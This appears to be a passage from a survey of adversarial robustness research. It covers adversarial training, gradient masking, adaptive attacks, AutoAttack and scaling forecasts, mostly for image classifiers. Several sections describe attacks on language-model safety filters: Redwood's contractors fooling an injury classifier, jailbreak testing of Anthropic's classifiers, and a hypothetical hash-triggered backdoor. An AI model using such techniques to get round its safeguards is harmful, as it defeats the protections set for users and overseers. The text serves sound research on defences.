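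With this strict threshold, even the first classifier, trained without adversarial examples, reduced the rate of injurious sentences from 2.4% to about 0.003%. After all the adversarial training, the estimate was 0.002%, but each figure is based on only two missed injuries in a test set of about 100,000 passages, so the difference is not meaningful.

Contractors with the editing tool took about 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and about 26 minutes to find one in the last. Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the failures found in the others. The last classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. Passages that fooled the last classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too. Retraining apparently fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

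A low error rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a classifier is hard to fool. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading random outputs would expect to find one failure in about 33,000 sentences. Even after adversarial training, a contractor who was trying to find a failure needed less than half an hour.

Redwood's researchers later judged their first public account too positive. They had wanted a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and they had fallen well short. One of them spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and produced a passage in which a character plainly dies, but the classifier put the probability of injury at only 0.1%. The tool had made the work ten times as fast in an informal test with one contractor, but a later comparison found that it only about doubled the speed.

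They also found that the classifier had not learned properly from its adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of the strict one, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted edits in a validation set, although people had labelled most such edits injurious. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of their particular attack and respond cautiously to them. Generated digits carry the same risk, although people had written the examples in this case.

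Redwood's researchers did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. The classifier was small, with about 300 million weights, and most of the contractors' passages were borderline cases rather than obvious injuries. Redwood had also retrained the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted edits, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. More frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones.

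Human writers might miss some failures, however many writers there are. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves only when a standard scrambling function, applied to its input, gives a result whose first 80 bits are zero. Someone who examined the model's weights might discover this rule, but they would have to try about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, inputs to find one that triggers it. This is an extreme case of Taylor and colleagues' objection, because recognising a dangerous input is easy but making one is almost impossible. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that future methods should let the adversary present evidence of a failure that is more general than a specific example.

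### Generators that imitate human adversaries

Adversarial examples written by people are slow to collect, so Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues at Google trained a language model on such examples and used it to write more (*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, 2023).

Their main test was ANLI, a collection of statements that people wrote over several rounds to fool a model. The model takes a short text and a statement and predicts whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the simpler of their two methods, the generator is given the text and the desired answer and learns to write the statement a human adversary wrote. In the second, a very small classifier checks the statement as the generator writes it and steers each next word towards the desired answer.

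Both methods set the label before generating the text, just as Song and colleagues' generator sets it before generating an image. The small classifier would normally be far too weak to judge adversarial text, so Sinha and colleagues trained it on the same human examples that the generator starts from. The generator mostly recombines phrases from those examples. It combined a statement about the growing population of Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain resort to claim that the population of Crystal Mountain had grown.

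| Test data | Trained on human attacks only | With imitations added |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, same round | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| ANLI, next round | 32.5% | 43.4% |
| ANLI, round after that | 29.4% | 40.2% |

Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so training on the human attacks alone left the classifier no better than chance on later rounds. Adding the imitations raised this by about 11 percentage points, and even 500 human examples were enough to make the imitations useful. The generator was no better at the task than the classifier, so the gain did not come from a more capable model's knowledge. On a hate-speech task, the improvement on a later round was much smaller. The chance that the classifier ranked a hateful comment above a harmless one rose from 77% to 79%.

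Training on synthetic attacks that were not modeled on human examples made the classifier worse against human attackers. A generator's success rate, the accuracy of its labels and the similarity of its examples to past attacks did not predict how much those examples would help. Accurate labels are therefore not enough if the examples do not resemble what real adversaries do. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the later rounds came from people who had attacked other models, and that nobody attacked the newly trained classifiers. Redwood's contractors did attack each new version, which is a harder test.

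### Labels from written rules

By 2025, language models could write convincing examples of almost any kind of text, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used such examples to train filters for its own systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works for nearly every forbidden question.

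The developers begin with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the system should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers in each category, and rewords and translates them for variety. The developers train two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

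Each text gets the label of the category the developers asked for, so people write the rules instead of judging each example. If the rules change, the developers can generate a new training set without hiring contractors to relabel the old one. The method relies on the language model to follow instructions, since if it writes a harmless text when asked for a harmful one, the text will still be labeled "harmful". But most of this text does not come from a search for the classifier's errors, so the selection effect that spoiled so many of the generated 1s should be weaker.

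False alarms matter more here than they did for Redwood, because a story generator can discard half of its sentences and write others, while a chatbot that refuses a legitimate question fails its user. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, an improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In a public test in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

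*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), describes a successor that needs less computation. The earlier output filter checked only the answer, whereas the new one checks the request and the answer together. A lightweight classifier screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The system also uses linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that use the chatbot's internal activity as input. They add little computation because the chatbot has already produced that activity. The full system needs one fortieth of the computation of the researchers' basic classifier for whole exchanges, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

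Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this system. None obtained answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The 1,700 hours can't be compared directly with Redwood's 26 minutes, because Redwood counted every failure, while Anthropic's testers needed one strategy that worked on all eight questions.

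## How a defence can look robust without being so

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and training can unintentionally push the measured value far above the true one. Researchers found this when they trained networks against attacks that take a single gradient step.

### Altered images that give away their labels

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of clean images and images altered with the fast gradient sign method, an attack meant to cause errors. The network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% of images whose pixel values the attack had changed by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale, so the attack roughly halved the error rate.

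They called this label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In the earlier linear example, the perturbation is −ε·y·sign(w), so the method adds the same pattern to every cat picture and subtracts it from every dog picture. Anyone who knows the pattern can work out the label without looking at the animal. A linear classifier cannot use this information, because the perturbation always lowers its score for the correct class, but a deep network can learn to treat the full-strength pattern as a clue.

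The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues stepped towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which does not require the correct label. It also disappeared when they took many small steps, probably because the resulting patterns are harder to predict. But removing the leak did not make the network robust. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained on single steps towards the least likely class, under attacks that each have a budget of 8/255.

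| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate against single-step attacks as on clean images. Against many-step attacks, it was about as vulnerable as the undefended network, and slightly more vulnerable in the last row.

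*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true labels, and argues that this leaking can always occur after one-step training. In its measurements, a step along the gradient sometimes lowered the loss, which the attacker was trying to raise.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A simple way to produce it is to multiply a classifier's scores by a large number. If the linear classifier that gave a cat picture a score of 0.48 has all its scores multiplied by 1,000, its answers stay the same, because no score changes sign. But the probability of "dog" is now about 10⁻²⁰⁸, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero too, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the picture unchanged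 and the classifier appears perfectly robust. The old perturbation still fools it, since it changes the score from 480 to −480.

Rounding the pixel values also masks the gradient, because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Randomness can mask it too, since the gradient an attacker computes on one run may be wrong on the next. Attackers can get around rounding by using a smooth approximation of it when they compute the gradient, and around randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs. They can also build the altered images on a different model and then use them against the defended one.

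A network can learn to mask its gradient without any such component. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that the robustness from one-step training was mainly due to gradient masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it takes much less computation than PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could produce real robustness, but small changes to the procedure made it fail completely. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts.

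| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

When training failed, a reasonably robust network lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the data, even on its training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In the example in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened around the 13th pass, and accuracy against one-step attacks jumped just as accuracy against PGD dropped. A developer who tested only against one-step attacks would have thought that training had improved.

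Wong and colleagues suspected the training images were too uniform. A full step from the original image moves almost every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on the values in between. Suppose the loss for one image is 0.1 when a pixel pattern has strength 0, rises to 3 at strength 4, and falls back to 0.1 at strength 8. One step of size 8 jumps over the peak, while PGD steps of size 2 land on it. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations tended to have values between zero and the limit against the collapsed networks, but at the limit against healthy ones. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise describes the network as learning to defeat the one-step attack through gradient masking.

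A random start supplies some of the missing values, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that networks trained with random starts could still collapse, as could those trained with another fast method that reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. The paper proposes a penalty that keeps the gradient similar at nearby points, which prevented the collapse but slowed training. The problem persists, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain one-step training among its baselines to show whether newer methods avoid it.

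The failure is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran five PGD steps on a single batch of training images after each pass and stopped training when accuracy on it fell. Stopping early preserved some robustness in runs that would otherwise have ended with none, but it lowered clean accuracy to about 71%.

The successful runs also show that a weak training attack does not always produce false robustness. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues could compute the exact share of test images for which no change of up to 0.1 would fool the network. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures because the calculation does not follow the gradient. The calculation is too slow for larger networks, so their developers have to rely on attacks to measure robustness.

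### Attacks designed for one defence

The best available check on a defence is an adaptive attack, designed for that defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks to test nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two used adversarial training. One of them was by Mądry and colleagues, and the tests did not disprove the robustness they had claimed for it.

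Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined, although the developers had tried to test them adaptively. The researchers had picked these cases to teach evaluation methods, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. Also in 2020, Wong and colleagues noted that adversarial training with PGD had remained robust while other defences failed.

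By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes one from a leading computer security conference whose results should have alerted the reviewers. Its developers reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large let an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing among ten digits, which gives about 10% accuracy.

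The same paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one. The developers explained that their defence removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the one they had used. He changed one line of their code, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers produced two more fixes, and he broke each by changing or removing a single line.

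In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how little effort breaking a defence can take. A defended CIFAR-10 classifier had 92% accuracy on clean images, and its developers' attack raised this to 100% on the images he tested. He changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini told his audience of AI alignment researchers that almost 10,000 papers had made very limited progress on this problem, even though image classifiers are unusually easy to test. The goal is simple to state, and anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can use the same method to attack one. Language models are harder to test because nobody has a formula for whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, and an attacker has to choose among separate words instead of adjusting pixel values smoothly. Carlini allowed that text might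 be easier to defend, because it offers an attacker fewer possible inputs than images do. But he worried that nobody would know whether a defence had worked, whereas he said he could find out in two days for an image defence.

### What a standard test can establish

Few defences get two days of an expert's attention. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong test that anyone could run without choosing the settings. It runs four attacks:

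- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while it raises the usual loss.
- APGD-T uses the same search to push the image towards particular wrong classes.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square changes square patches at random and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so a masked gradient does not affect it.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack fools the model on 40 and another on 35, with 25 images in common. Together they fool it on 50, so robust accuracy is at most 50%, compared with 60% and 65% for the two attacks separately. For models that use randomness, a separate version of the test averages the gradient over several runs.

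RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard, so developers cannot improve their rank by choosing a weak attack. A low score is conclusive, because anyone can check the altered images that fooled the model, but a high score can overstate robustness, because the attacks were not designed for the new defence. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from other attacks when these give a lower figure. They also restrict the leaderboard to models that have useful gradients, make no random choices and do not run an optimisation while they classify an image.

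### The multi-scale ensemble

The ensemble of intermediate layers in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how much results from AutoAttack and a tailored attack can differ. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to build a classifier that sees more as people do, and they tested their three-part design without adversarial training.

The first part of the defence imitates the small movements of the eye. The classifier receives four copies of each CIFAR image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, shifts and slight colour changes. The second part uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still indicated a dog. They therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and used all of these classifiers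 to produce the answer.

The third part, CrossMax, combines those answers so that one very confident mistake cannot determine the result. Suppose five predictors score "cat" and "dog". Four give 2 to cat and 1 to dog, but an attacker has made the fifth give 0 to cat and 20 to dog. The averages are 1.6 and 4.8, so ordinary averaging gives "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score, which leaves 0 and −1 for the first four and −20 and 0 for the fifth. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which is 0 for both here. It then takes the median for each class, 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the result is "cat". When CrossMax combines layers, it uses the third-highest score instead of the median.

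Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, measured with AutoAttack's version for random models. At the time, the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the combined networks' accuracy to about 78% and 51%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noted that the attacked images looked like their target classes to people, and took this as a further sign of robustness.

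The evidence had visible weaknesses. The 72% figure came from 128 test images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The classifier also gives different answers on different runs, and the result depends on the counting method. The headline figure for CIFAR-100 is 48.2%, but the same table lists 37.3% accuracy after the second attack.

CrossMax also makes the gradient harder for an attacker to use. The result depends only on the predictor that supplies the middle or third-highest score, and another predictor can take its place when the attacker changes the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this "cat-and-mouse-like setup" as an advantage. It may also explain why a standard attack fails where a tailored one succeeds.

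*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of the re-evaluation by Jie Zhang and colleagues, reported an accuracy near zero and concluded that the defence was not robust. But Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found an error in the attack, which ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. The largest change was 8 steps after the first round, about 16 after the second and about 24 after the third, and it could in principle reach 160. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake, and the team corrected the attack.

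| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | about 72% | about 48% |
| Re-evaluation, before the tailored attack | 62% | 48% |
| Re-evaluation, first version, over budget | near zero | near zero |
| Re-evaluation, corrected | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's reply, stronger model, preliminary | not given | over 20% |

The rows do not all describe the same model. Fort objected that the re-evaluation had used a quick demonstration version, and he tested a stronger one that combines all 54 layers of a larger network. He also reported that some successful attacks changed what people saw in the image, in which case the model's new answer may not be a mistake. Still, his own figure was just over 20%, less than half of the 48% that AutoAttack had suggested. Both sides' results indicate that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the robustness of this design. An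 ordinary network scores about zero, so the design did help, but much less than adversarial training.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report robustness without adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Their best version scored 56% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 73% on unaltered images.

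That score cannot be the model's true robust accuracy, because the same table lists 44.4% under APGD alone and 39.4% under 20 PGD steps. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy on the same images should never be higher under AutoAttack than under APGD alone. Ten PGD steps left accuracy at 73.8%, slightly above accuracy on clean images, although a single gradient step cut it to 48.0%. The method adds random noise to every image before classifying it, which may have weakened some of the attacks. Simpler classifiers trained on features from the same diffusion model scored only 4% or 5% under AutoAttack.

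Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Each unit in their network behaves like a rotating oscillator that synchronises with its neighbours, so a disturbance at one point should not spread easily. They train the network first to predict one view of an image from another, and then to classify. It reached 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the random version of AutoAttack, and 86.8% on clean images.

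Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell steadily from 79.8% to 76.1% as they increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. Square, which does not use the gradient, left accuracy higher, at 81.8%. They note that a typical sign of gradient masking would be Square reducing accuracy more than the gradient-based attack. But images built to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.6%, so an attacker with no access to the network's weights did better than AutoAttack, which had full access. Direct attacks usually do more damage than transferred images, as one did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

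This suggests that the direct attacks on the oscillator network missed errors, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. The robustness was also fragile. When they let each oscillator rotate in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

Other developers use adversarial purification, which cleans the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add noise to drown out the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous record. They say the method does not rely on masked gradients, and it helps that the denoising process is short enough for an attacker to compute the gradient through all of it. But they also conjecture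 that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". To the extent that the gain comes from this, a better attack could remove it.

All three classifiers use randomness when they process an image, as the multi-scale ensemble did. This makes their AutoAttack scores weaker evidence of robustness than the scores of a deterministic, adversarially trained network, though the classifiers may still be robust.

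### Signs of real robustness

None of these signs is proof, but a defence that lacks one of them probably has less robustness than its developers report:

- Accuracy under attack is never higher than clean accuracy.
- Many small steps do at least as much damage as one large step, and adding steps or random starts soon stops making a difference.
- An attacker who has the weights does more damage than one who transfers images from another model or sees only the scores.
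- Accuracy falls to the level of guessing once the budget is large enough to turn every image grey.
- A combination of attacks gives a figure no higher than its strongest member does.
- Every altered image stays within the budget when somebody measures it against the original.
- The score holds up when outside researchers have the code and design an attack for that particular defence.

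## What more data and larger models buy, and what accuracy they cost

Adversarial training has held up better under tailored attacks than other defences, but its early results on photographs were modest. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best later networks reach about 75%, and much of that gain came from more training images and larger networks. Unless stated otherwise, attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR scores below and 4/255 for the ImageNet scores.

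### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified its training images correctly even under attack. The network therefore had enough capacity to resist the attack, but its accuracy under attack on test images was only 47%.

They explain this with a model of two classes of 10,000-pixel images. Each pixel averages either +1 or −1 in the positive class and the opposite in the negative class, but random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern. A simple learner takes one labelled image and uses its pixel values as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing their signs if the image comes from the negative class. On a new image from the positive class, the classifier's score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about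 2,600, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.25 cannot erase a pattern of strength 1, but can lower the classifier's score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. These weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1, so the score drops by about 10,200 and the classifier gets about half the images wrong. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 0.5 and the average size falls to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,500, which almost never changes the answer.

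In this model, one example is generally enough for good clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With too few examples, even the best estimate of the class pattern is so faint that an attacker can subtract it from every image in one class and add it to every image in the other. The two classes then look the same to the learner, so no rule can classify the images better than guessing.

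The size of the gap depends on the data, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also concludes. If every pixel is either fully black or fully white, a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each value, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits it needed, but made no difference on CIFAR-10. The gap also depends on how strict the goal is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that it can disappear for some families of classifiers if the developer accepts errors on a tiny share of the permitted changes, though this gives little protection against an attacker who searches for those changes.

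### Robust overfitting

A shortage of images is also visible during training. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they have fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks often get worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in training step size, then fell to 48.6% while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. This decline is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects networks trained against many-step attacks.

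The best remedy they found was to stop training early. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, against the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Both figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test images, which understates the error of both methods, but the comparison suggests that stopping at the right point gained about as much as several years of new training methods. Neither larger networks nor smoother training schedules prevented the decline. Penalties on large weights and the usual ways of varying the training images helped somewhat, but no more than stopping early. Adding unlabelled photographs was the only remedy that sometimes did better.

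### Training images from diffusion models

Extra photographs had already raised one large network's robust accuracy from 57.14%, when it trained on CIFAR-10 alone, to 65.87%. The extra pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive images.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, obtained a similar gain without any outside photographs:

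1. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. They generated new images and let the ordinary classifier label them.
3. They adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

With a million generated images the large network reached 63.58%, and with 100 million it reached 66.10%. Any attacker could fool the classifier that labelled these images, but images generated without searching for its errors are rarely adversarial. Even when the labelling classifier had a clean accuracy of only 74.47%, the large network reached 59.83%.

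The generator learned only from those 50,000 images, so its value must lie in the variety it adds. Gowal and colleagues compared several generators by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better), and by whether the generated images were spread out like the real ones. A diffusion model had a slightly worse FID than StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (3.15 against 2.57), but its images covered the real ones more evenly and produced a classifier with higher robust accuracy (60.73% against 58.17%). Even blurry coloured blobs, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class, raised robust accuracy by almost a percentage point when they made up a fifth of the training images.

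Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same procedure and substituted a newer diffusion model. Theirs draws an image of a requested class, so the request supplies the label. When they needed only a million images they generated five million and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest for each class. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 70.69% and a clean accuracy of 93.25%. A smaller network, trained for the same number of steps each time, shows the effect of the number of images:

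| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point | Robust accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by 500,000 images, which is good evidence that too little data had caused it. Further images added little here because the network was too small to use them. Longer training had previously hurt, but now it helped. With 20 million generated images, the same design rose from 63.8% after 400 passes to 67.3% after 2,400.

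Improving poor generated images raises robust accuracy much more than improving good ones. A diffusion model builds an image by removing noise in steps. With five steps, the FID (lower is better) was 35.54 and the classifier's robust accuracy was 57.78%. Ten steps gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that quality is the main reason generated images help. They cite earlier evidence that such images are easier to classify than real photographs, and they find that networks trained on them encode class information in fewer internal directions.

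The method has done less for larger photographs. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues' generated images raised robust accuracy by only 0.86 points, to 45.30%.

### A formula for the effect of scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the results:

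loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, and the formula divides it into three parts:

- A/N^α is the loss due to the limited size of the network, where N is its number of weights. It shrinks towards zero as the network grows.
- B′/D^β is the loss due to the limited number of training images, D. It shrinks as the developer adds images.
- E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless images of the same quality.

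The researchers estimated the constants A, α and β from the training runs. The primes mark the quantities that depend on image quality. For example, E′ = E·(1 + FID)^s, where s is another fitted constant, so worse images raise the floor E′. B′ has the same form with its own exponent. With perfect images the FID is 0, so E′ = E and B′ = B.

The loss falls slowly. Suppose the floor is 0.56, the estimate for one good generator, the other two terms are 0.10 each, and both exponents are 0.5. The total loss is then 0.76. A network four times as large, trained on four times as many images, halves both terms and lowers the loss to 0.66. Computation grows with N × D, so this takes 16 times as much. Another 16-fold increase lowers the loss only to 0.61.

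The formula implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A much longer run, with 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

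They also used the formula to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. They put human performance at about 90% after a small test with people. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

### How far to trust the forecast

The formula works well near the data used to fit it. It predicted the losses on two sets of generated images left out of the fit, and the networks that the researchers designed using it beat the record. The forecast for 10³⁰ operations is much less certain, because that is nearly a billion times the computation of the largest run. The fitted runs used networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, trained on 5 million to 100 million images. The forecast also assumes a generator with an FID of 0, which nobody has, and relies on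 converting predicted losses into accuracies.

The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula, which assumes that loss has a floor. Bartoldson and colleagues tried two formulas with a floor, which put it at 0.55 and 0.56 for images from one generator. They also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor. For the same images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below both floors. The three fits agree over the range of the experiments, so the experiments alone cannot show whether or where the curve flattens.

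All the runs used one family of networks, one dataset and one training method. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is a good reason not to expect scaling up this method to solve the problem by itself, but a better method or architecture could change the estimate by a large factor.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed over whether scale would remove the remaining errors. Robust accuracy has kept rising with data and network size, as Christiano expected, though each further point takes a far larger increase in scale than the last. A ceiling near 90% would support Yudkowsky only if people could still classify the other 10% of attacked images correctly.

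### The scores in 2026

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported higher scores without further training. They take an adversarially trained network and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training images. Before each activation function, they then replace any value within a set threshold of its channel's mean with that mean. If a channel has a mean of 0 and the threshold is 0.2, a value of 0.15 becomes 0 and a value of 0.35 is unchanged. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but leave room for an attack. The method raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%.

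But MeanSparse's operation is flat around the mean, so it can mask the gradient just as rounding does. When evaluators used an adaptive attack that approximates the gradient through the flat part, RobustBench lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adaptive attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network. MeanSparse therefore does not seem to add robustness on either dataset.

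Changing the architecture has helped more. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate. Transformers had done poorly on small datasets because they overfit, but training on 50 million of Wang and colleagues' generated images solved that problem. A larger transformer and longer training each added about a point, and together they raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%.

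| CIFAR-10 network | Different generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network of 2020, no extra data | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

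In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first and did not list this transformer. The transformer used a sixth as many different images as that network, which shows how inaccurate a forecast based on one architecture can be.

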